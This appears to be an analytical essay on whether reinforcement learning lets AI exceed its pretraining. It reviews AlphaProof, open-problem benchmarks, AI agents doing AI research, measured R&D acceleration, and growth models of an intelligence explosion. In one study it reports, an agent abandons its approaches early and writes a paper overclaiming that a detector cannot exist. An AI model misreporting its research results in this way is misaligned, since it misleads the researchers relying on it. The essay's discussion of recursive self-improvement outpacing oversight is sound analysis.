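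Hubert and colleagues tested the network at different stages of this training, using the same search of 4,000 simulations per problem. The share of unseen problems it solved rose steadily from its level before any reinforcement learning. The final network solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with only 300 simulations, while earlier versions did not reach 30% even with vastly more search. This is strong evidence against the elicitation ceiling in this setting, at least for the amounts of search they tried, because the early network's failures were not just due to a lack of attempts.

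### Training on one hard problem

AlphaProof can also run the loop on a single theorem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the theorem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of the trained network then continues training on the variants and the original together until it proves the original or runs out of time. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning.

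They compared it with longer searches on non-geometry problems from past Olympiads and on problems from the Putnam, an American university competition. The computing figures are averages per problem.

| Method | Computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
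| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants solved more problems, but it used up to a thousand times as much computing as the longest search. Between 2 minutes and 12 hours of search, the score on the Olympiad problems rose about 4 points for each tenfold increase in computing. If that had continued to 500 TPU-days, search alone would have reached about 56%, close to the 58.3% from training on variants. The real gap may be wider, because searches often give smaller returns as they grow, but the table has no search of that size to compare.

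At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It did not solve the other two, both in combinatorics. Each proof took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Human contestants have only nine hours for all six problems. Hubert and colleagues add that competition problems use a fixed set of known concepts, while research mathematics often needs new ones.

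### Half of the loop at a time

Some systems use only part of this cycle. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the results of searches run by other networks. Those networks, derived from MuZero, first learned four small board games, including Connect4 and a simplified Othello, by playing against themselves. They then searched many positions, running 50 simulations at each. A program turned the results into short written comparisons of the best move, an alternative and the opponent's likely reply, and replayed each line of play to check it.

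The language model chose a move in the same positions without the comparison in its input. Training moved its probability for each token towards that of a frozen teacher model whose input included the comparison.

A 4-billion-parameter base model improved from 24.1 to 36.6 on average across six mathematics benchmarks, although its training contained only games. It also won 45% of its matches at games it had not practised, up from 15%. But Molfetta and colleagues also ran a control in which the training examples came from a simple bot that followed fixed rules and did no search. That version reached 33.9 in mathematics and won 35% of its matches, so nearly four fifths of the gain in mathematics appeared without search. The win rates for this model are all multiples of five points, which suggests about 20 matches per figure, so the gap between 45% and 35% may be only two matches.

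The gains also shrank for models that already reasoned well. An 8-billion-parameter model in reasoning mode rose from 74.9 to 75.0 in mathematics, and a Llama model of the same size fell from 19.5 to 19.2. Most of the large gain therefore seems to come from a base model learning to compare options before it answers, which is closer to elicitation than to absorbing skill from a superhuman player. The transfer also happens only once, not in a loop, because the language model never searches.

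AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches without training the model on what it finds. Gemini models suggest changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions go into the prompt for the next suggestions. Among other results, it found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. Google DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve in its own AI development.

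The model's weights stay the same throughout, so AlphaEvolve improves on a problem only by storing better programs. On an unrelated problem, it starts with the same model, and the search takes as much computation as it would have at the beginning. Still, a fixed model found something that mathematicians had missed for over 50 years, so a new result does not by itself show that reinforcement learning expanded what a model can do.

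### Open problems under controlled conditions

In 2026, AI systems began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The best-controlled test is *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Tom Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Bloom maintains a website of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and interesting enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

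A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It works alone, without internet access, and gets one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A separate program then checks that the submission proves exactly the original statement and rebuilds the proof from scratch, so a model can't pass by changing a definition.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, which brought its total to 5.

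| Problem number | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

In Problem 1, posed in 1931, Erdős asked how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if no two different selections from them have the same sum. The powers of two work, so four numbers can be 1, 2, 4 and 8. But 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and the largest of them is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by constructing sets whose largest number is as small a fraction of 2^n as anyone likes, if n is large enough.

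All the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems solved none of them. Astra may still be able to solve some of the 56. If it solves a problem in one attempt out of three, it would still fail three attempts in a row about 30% of the time.

Nobody knew a solution to the FrontierMath Erdős problems when the test began, so a model could not simply recite a published proof. That mistake had caused embarrassment in October 2025, when an OpenAI vice-president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had in fact found existing solutions that the website didn't list (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Adamczewski and Bloom also caution that a famous problem can sometimes be solved with a small change to a known method. They have not yet had time to judge how new the ideas in Astra's proofs are.

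The list of open problems has since shrunk quickly. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and says that most results came from one fixed procedure, with an average of three hours of "ChatGPT Pro" computing each (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that three hours of this computing uses 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000.

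OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases for another 27%. The most striking claim concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2. The manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros in only a narrowing sliver of that region. OpenAI says this result did not come from the standard procedure, so it may have taken far more computing.

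Three kinds of check have begun. Lean has verified complete proofs for 42% of the results, or about 156. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements match the original problems. Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. This risk is small for the zeta result, because its statement takes nine lines and relies on Mathlib's existing definition, and someone has already repeated the Lean check. The risk is larger where a statement needs many new definitions.

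Human readers have to check the other results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others, as Retraction Watch found and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. The error rate is hard to estimate from withdrawals among so few manuscripts in so short a time, because experts had hardly begun to read them. Reading them is also hard. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

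The third check is for earlier work. After OpenAI published ten results by Astra in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. According to Leech and colleagues, the zeta manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. This reliance on existing work suggests that many of these results lie within the information limit, as new consequences of known mathematics. A combination that nobody had found is still a discovery, and human mathematicians also build on existing methods.

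The release is poor evidence for how often the model succeeds. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. FrontierMath Erdős has far fewer solutions but records every failure and what it cost, so its 3% success rate is easier to interpret.

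### Which part of the system found the proofs?

The verified proofs show that a model can produce mathematics that was not in its training text and that skilled people had looked for without success. The model has therefore surpassed human skill on these problems. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning made the proofs possible or whether they were already in the base model's effective support and could have been found with enough sampling. Better pretraining could also explain them, and so could the amount of search, as AlphaEvolve's results illustrate.

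In FrontierMath Erdős, all five models had the same tools and budget, so search alone cannot explain why only Astra succeeded. Luck is also an unlikely explanation. If each of the other four models had an even chance of solving each of problems 74 and 126, which Astra solved every time, the chance of all eight attempts failing would be 1 in 256. The elaborate agent software around the models probably mattered little, since a test on a different set of open conjectures found no difference between this kind of software and a basic version with few tools. The difference must come mostly from the models' weights, but pretraining and reinforcement learning both shape the weights, and the models differ in both.

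The missing experiment is to run Astra's base model on the same problems with the same search. Epoch AI could test only finished models because OpenAI has not released the base model. OpenAI has not named the model behind the October manuscripts, and nothing in the accounts of that release points to results from its base model.

Lean would make the comparison unusually clean because a lucky guess can't pass as a proof, which removes the main objection to pass@k with many attempts. Problem 74 would be a good place to start because Astra solved it in all six attempts, at an average cost of about $160. A thousand attempts by the base model at the same price would cost about $160,000, less than Epoch AI spent on all its experiments with Astra. If five succeeded, reinforcement learning would have mainly made a rare success reliable. If none did, we could be 95% confident that the base model's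 chance of success per attempt is below about 0.3%, and the case that reinforcement learning expanded what the model can do would be much stronger.

A base model continues text and may not know how to run tools or keep working for 15 hours, so it would fail for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. The laboratory would first have to teach it the format with a small amount of supervised training, without teaching it any new mathematics, and critics could argue about whether the laboratory had succeeded.

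AlphaProof avoids this difficulty because its search handles the format and needs only the next tactic from the network. Hubert and colleagues could therefore run the same search with the network from before reinforcement learning. Bailey and colleagues made a similar comparison on a smaller scale with their unchanged starting prover. In both cases, reinforcement learning did more than search alone, but both systems specialised in Lean and worked mostly on problems with known solutions. Only the laboratories have the models needed to test whether the same is true of the 2026 results on open problems.

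## AI systems that do AI research

Outsiders can't tell whether better pretraining or more reinforcement learning produced the 2026 proofs. An AI system that does research can change both. It can build training environments, and it can also change its successor's base model by writing a new filter for the pretraining data, altering the architecture or proposing a longer pretraining run.

If a model solves a certain kind of problem only once in a million attempts, reinforcement learning almost never finds a success to reward. A research agent might write a program that generates such problems with worked solutions, and add them to the next model's pretraining data. If the new base model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, ordinary reinforcement learning can improve it from there. In Ma and Anand's grid puzzles, 250 carefully chosen examples had a similar effect, while reinforcement learning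 alone had none.

The agent only needs the research step to lie within its effective support, even if it can't solve the problems itself. Here that step is writing a program that generates problems and answers. Similarly, the people who built AlphaZero didn't have to be able to beat it at chess.

A ceiling could still apply to the research itself. An agent also samples its research ideas, and useful ones may be as rare among its proposals as correct proofs of hard theorems are among its answers. Testing an idea usually takes far more computing than checking a proof. If each test takes eight days on one graphics processor, a laboratory with 10,000 processors would need about eight days to find an idea that the agent proposes once in 10,000 attempts, and more than two years to find one that it proposes once in a million.

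The agent could also misjudge its results. Suppose it tries 1,000 changes to a training recipe, of which 10 help, and its test passes 80% of the helpful changes but also 5% of the useless ones by chance. About 58 changes pass, and only 8 of them help. More computing would help here, because repeating the tests would remove most of the false positives. It helps less when a change improves a small model but harms a large one, or when the benchmark measures the wrong thing, because someone has to suspect the problem first.

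### One research cycle, step by step

Suppose a laboratory wants to stop reinforcement learning from making a model's answers too alike.

| Step | In this example | What checks it | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Someone proposes a bonus for varied answers | Nothing, until an experiment ends | Judgement about which idea to try |
| Code | An agent adds the bonus to the training program | Tests, within minutes | Little, except a human reviewer where the company requires one |
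| Small experiment | Small models train with and without the bonus | Scores such as pass@k | Hours or days of computing |
| Reading the results | Someone decides whether the gain is real and why it appeared | Repeat runs catch luck, but no program checks the explanation | Judgement, and often another experiment |
| Full training run | The bonus goes into the next large model | Benchmarks, after the run | Weeks or months on thousands of chips, and a decision to start |

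In AI research, only code has a fast and fairly reliable verifier. The verifier for a small experiment is slower and uses more computing, and a full run can be attempted only a very few times.

When coding gets faster, the other parts of research limit the overall speed. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it 12 times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would at most double the speed. This is Amdahl's law, originally a rule about computers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at the company, and that staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue.

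Computing power is another limit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that within a week of new security rules restricting work on Astra in August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so OpenAI's researchers evidently had other uses waiting for it.

Pretraining is the step that changes the base model most, and people still decide when it starts. Tech Trenches' newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its alignment work. It also notes that no outsider can check the original date. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

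### Tasks that come with a score

Agents have improved fastest on research tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up.

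Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speed-up as a speed-up of real training, because the number depends on how much the starting program could be improved. A program can only become 52 times as fast if it wasted about 98% of its running time, and experts have presumably removed most of the waste from a laboratory's main training code. The comparisons between models, and with a person on the same task, are more informative than the number.

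Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list other successes of this kind, including agents that beat human experts at optimising the training of a language model about as capable as GPT-2. In all of them, as in AlphaEvolve, a program scores each attempt, so an agent can make a change, keep it if the score improves and try again.

In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of combined running time, perhaps ten times as long as the two people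 worked.

The agents designed every experiment themselves, which goes well beyond tuning a program. But people chose the question and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A high score on small models does not guarantee that a result will hold on larger ones.

### How much of the work the agents do

AI laboratories also measure how much of their own research their models do. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, calculates that the increase still implies that researchers are more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and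 as concise as the old, but some of his colleagues disagree.

Staff estimates are higher and less reliable. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview allowed about four times as much output as working without AI. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and its own research has shown that people estimate such gains badly. Even an accurate answer would cover only one person's tasks and not the time spent waiting between them.

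Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure this work more systematically. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's involvement on a scale from AL0 (none) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work, the AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

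Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous.

An obvious weakness of the index is that the company's model rates its own contribution. The rise from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the speed of the change, because many kinds of work could have been just below AL4 in February and reached it at about the same time. A share of tasks does not show whether those tasks are the ones that limit progress. Claude could lead most of the debugging while people still make every decision about the next model's architecture.

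In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of them long enough to keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work the company hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

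Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged success, and the results exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. Such tasks are probably more common in exploratory research than in repairing code.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output in all six had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the text that agents wrote. Length is a poor measure of how much planning agents do, since choosing between two experiments can take one sentence and coding them can take thousands of lines. OpenAI also writes that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

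In at least one public case, a model has helped to produce another. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page system card, the document that describes the models and their safety tests. Post-training starts from an existing base model, so the case doesn't show an agent improving the base model.

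### Whether research has sped up

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) recounts that in its August risk report, the company did not believe its models had reached this threshold, a position it held for about three months.

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, until the end of October, and published its findings on 5 November. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and included three non-public models. Since October 2025, the scores had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the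 true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If AI contributed 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. That is slightly less than a doubling, but the 80% and the 0.9 are both far too uncertain for the difference to matter.

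The estimate also depends on the method of analysis and the models included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', or its earlier scores may have understated what its models could do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself cautions that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR also notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it could exaggerate the real improvement.

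The published evidence can't show what the agents contributed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the faster progress came from better base models, better reinforcement learning or both, a distinction that matters for whether reinforcement learning can take models past the limits of their pretraining.

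According to METR, the agents work mainly as assistants to researchers, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The pace could double even if people chose every direction, provided that the agents carried out those choices much faster.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company amended the prospectus for its share sale to announce that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),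 thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning line.

### Questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on the research steps that lack a fast verifier. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agent could not see the papers. The researchers who wrote each submission then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data the model is suited to.

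Claude Opus 4.8 ran each project for six days with $3,000 of model use, separate GPU credits and full web access. It read the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments without human help on the engineering, although most collaborators the team had surveyed expected it to get stuck in errors. The authors still clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

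The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and the authors recognised them as close to their own early approaches. But the agents responded poorly when those ideas failed. In the project on tables, the agent tried six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, based on results from small or artificial datasets. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried another. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". In the personas project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

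The ideas were therefore within the agents' effective support, at least as starting points. The agents lacked the judgement to tell whether an idea was bad or had only been tested badly, even with help from AI reviewers. The reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the human authors later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a verifier that reliably judged research could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. A model could then practise judgement. But both papers in the experiment were bad, so it can't distinguish a discerning reviewer from one that rejects nearly everything.

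The test has clear limits. It rests on only two papers, and the graders had already committed to their own answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure, which may have encouraged the negative results. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software reproduced most of the failures, although that model found a real dataset, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company restricts its use for frontier AI research, and newer models have appeared since.

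Anthropic has some evidence that its models' research judgement is improving. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher took an unhelpful detour, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's. It judged the model's suggestion better in 51% of comparisons for the best model of November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

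These were moments when the person had chosen badly. On 127 others, where the person's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20%. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would win about 42% overall. The trend is still informative, and it is the only public series of its kind among these measures. The series covers single steps within an investigation that a person had already chosen, and the judge and the competing models come from the same family.

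How much these weaknesses matter depends on how AI advances. Anthropic argues that new architectures and other great ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. If so, agents would produce better base models even if people kept choosing the research directions. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. Anthropic acknowledges that more computing and data might not give agents the judgement of a great researcher, and that going further might require a new idea.

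In a direct test, an agent would choose a change to pretraining, decide from small experiments whether to keep it, and follow it through a large run. The laboratory would then compare the old and new base models by pass@k on problems the old one never solved. This test would resemble the comparison missing for the Astra proofs. The laboratories have so far published figures for code, tasks, hours and benchmark points, but no result of this kind.

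## What each kind of limit implies for an intelligence explosion

Even if AI agents can improve the next base model, an intelligence explosion requires each improvement to speed up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Simple growth models describe this balance, and the effect of an elicitation ceiling on it would depend on how firm the ceiling is.

### Adding up the gains

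Suppose the first round of improvement adds 1 unit to a model's ability, and each later round adds g times as much as the round before. (In the search example, g was the gain itself, not this ratio.) The total gain is 1 + g + g² + …, which approaches 1/(1 − g) if g is below 1. At g = 0.5, all the rounds together add only twice as much as the first.

| g | Total after 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Eventual total |
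|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 57 | No limit |

After five rounds, a loop that will level off at 10 units has added 4.1 units, and one that will never level off has added 6.1. Early progress is therefore a poor guide to whether a loop will level off, especially since g probably falls as the easy improvements run out.

This sum is over rounds, but an explosion also depends on how long each round takes. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that ability can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each round takes a month and successive rounds multiply ability by 2, 4, 8 and so on, ability grows faster than exponentially but is still finite on any date.

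*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for a weaker condition, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. Most practical worries are about the weaker condition, since even in a few months of it AI could advance faster than the institutions that oversee it can adapt.

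### Returns to software research

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, gives the loop a threshold that researchers can try to measure. It considers a scenario in which AI systems do all AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed, so only software can improve. Software includes architectures, training methods, data and the tools around a model. It "doubles" when the same chips produce twice as much useful thinking.

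Their key quantity, r, is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1, each software doubling takes twice as much research as the last. But the last doubling also doubled the number of AI researchers, so the pace stays constant. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Each later doubling needs three times as many papers as the last in one version of the example, and 1.5 times as many in the other.

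| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (3 times as many each time) | Months | Papers needed (1.5 times as many) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

In the version with tripling, r is about 0.6 and progress slows down. In the other, r is about 1.7 and the doubling times add up to 8 months, at which point the formula gives infinite progress. In reality, r would fall towards zero as software approached physical limits.

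A loop below the threshold could still be fast for a while. If software first doubles in a month and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The five doublings give about a 30-fold improvement in under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this very roughly with the current pace of AI progress from software, chips and spending combined.

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast algorithms improved with how fast the number of people working on them grew. The research group Epoch AI estimated 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. Eth and Davidson add gains that these figures leave out and guess that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. But computing power was also growing during this progress, so they lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips. The threshold lies inside that range.

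According to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Davidson had earlier put the chance of a software-only explosion at about 65% and guessed that it would last for two or three factors of ten. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill are more cautious in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They think that estimates of r rest on weak data and misspecified models, and that targeted experiments would be more informative.

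### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself, while people still do much of the research. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (extra AI capability from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research plays the same role as r. Eth and Davidson's case, in which AI does everything, sets the other two factors so that doubling software doubles research effort. If all three factors stay constant, their product is the g of the simple sum, because it is the size of each improvement relative to the one before.

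Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which implies a return to research of 1. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index. They have almost no direct evidence on how much research effort more capable models add, so they calculate how much the loop would need to sustain itself. Each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

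The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. If AI did not affect productivity then and makes it four times as high now, as Anthropic's staff have reported, each point raised productivity by about 9%. The product is then 0.56, so a human improvement in algorithms would eventually grow to about 2.3 times its original size, but progress would not keep accelerating without outside help.

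This result depends heavily on its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would lower the product to between 0.14 and 0.28. But they also list an estimate by Ho that algorithms improve tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of a tripling would lower the threshold to about 7% per point and raise the product to nearly 1.2, above the level at which the loop sustains itself.

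An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last 4 would be 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. In a METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

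### If the ceiling holds everywhere

If there is a firm elicitation ceiling, the g of the training loop soon falls towards zero. For example, if a base model solves 20% of a set of problems on one attempt and 60% within a thousand attempts, reinforcement learning can raise its first-attempt score by at most about 40 percentage points. Further gains require a new base model.

Progress would then depend on how often a laboratory completes a new pretraining run. A laboratory that completes two runs a year has four chances in two years to raise the ceiling, however quickly its agents write code between runs. But the agents could make each run more productive by improving the data and the architecture, and they could also shorten the runs. Eth and Davidson describe a laboratory that uses a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to cut the length of a run to a third and spends the remaining factor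 of ten on training a more powerful system. Repeated gains of this kind would shorten the loop, as Ord's condition requires.

A firm ceiling on the training loop would therefore delay an explosion without ruling it out, provided that the research needed for the next base model is within the current model's reach. A shortage of chips could be a more serious obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress has depended on ever larger training runs. They illustrate an extreme version with the formula

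C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the laboratory has more chips.

The resulting progress would be broad, because pretraining on text about many subjects improves many abilities at once. It would also need more human data than either of the other cases, since a base model's range of abilities comes largely from the text it was trained on. Agents could supply some of the missing training data by writing programs that generate solved problems, but mostly in fields where a program can check the solutions.

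### If the ceiling lifts only where answers can be checked

AlphaProof's results suggest that reinforcement learning can exceed a limit of pretraining in fields with a reliable verifier. In a 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam predicts "narrow superintelligence" in such fields, including mathematics, games and parts of programming.

Progress in these fields could be very fast and need little new human data, although published self-play systems still tend to plateau. Progress in the rest of the economy would be much slower. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter elsewhere. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI research could accelerate while AI's usefulness to a hospital or a law firm kept growing at the same pace as before.

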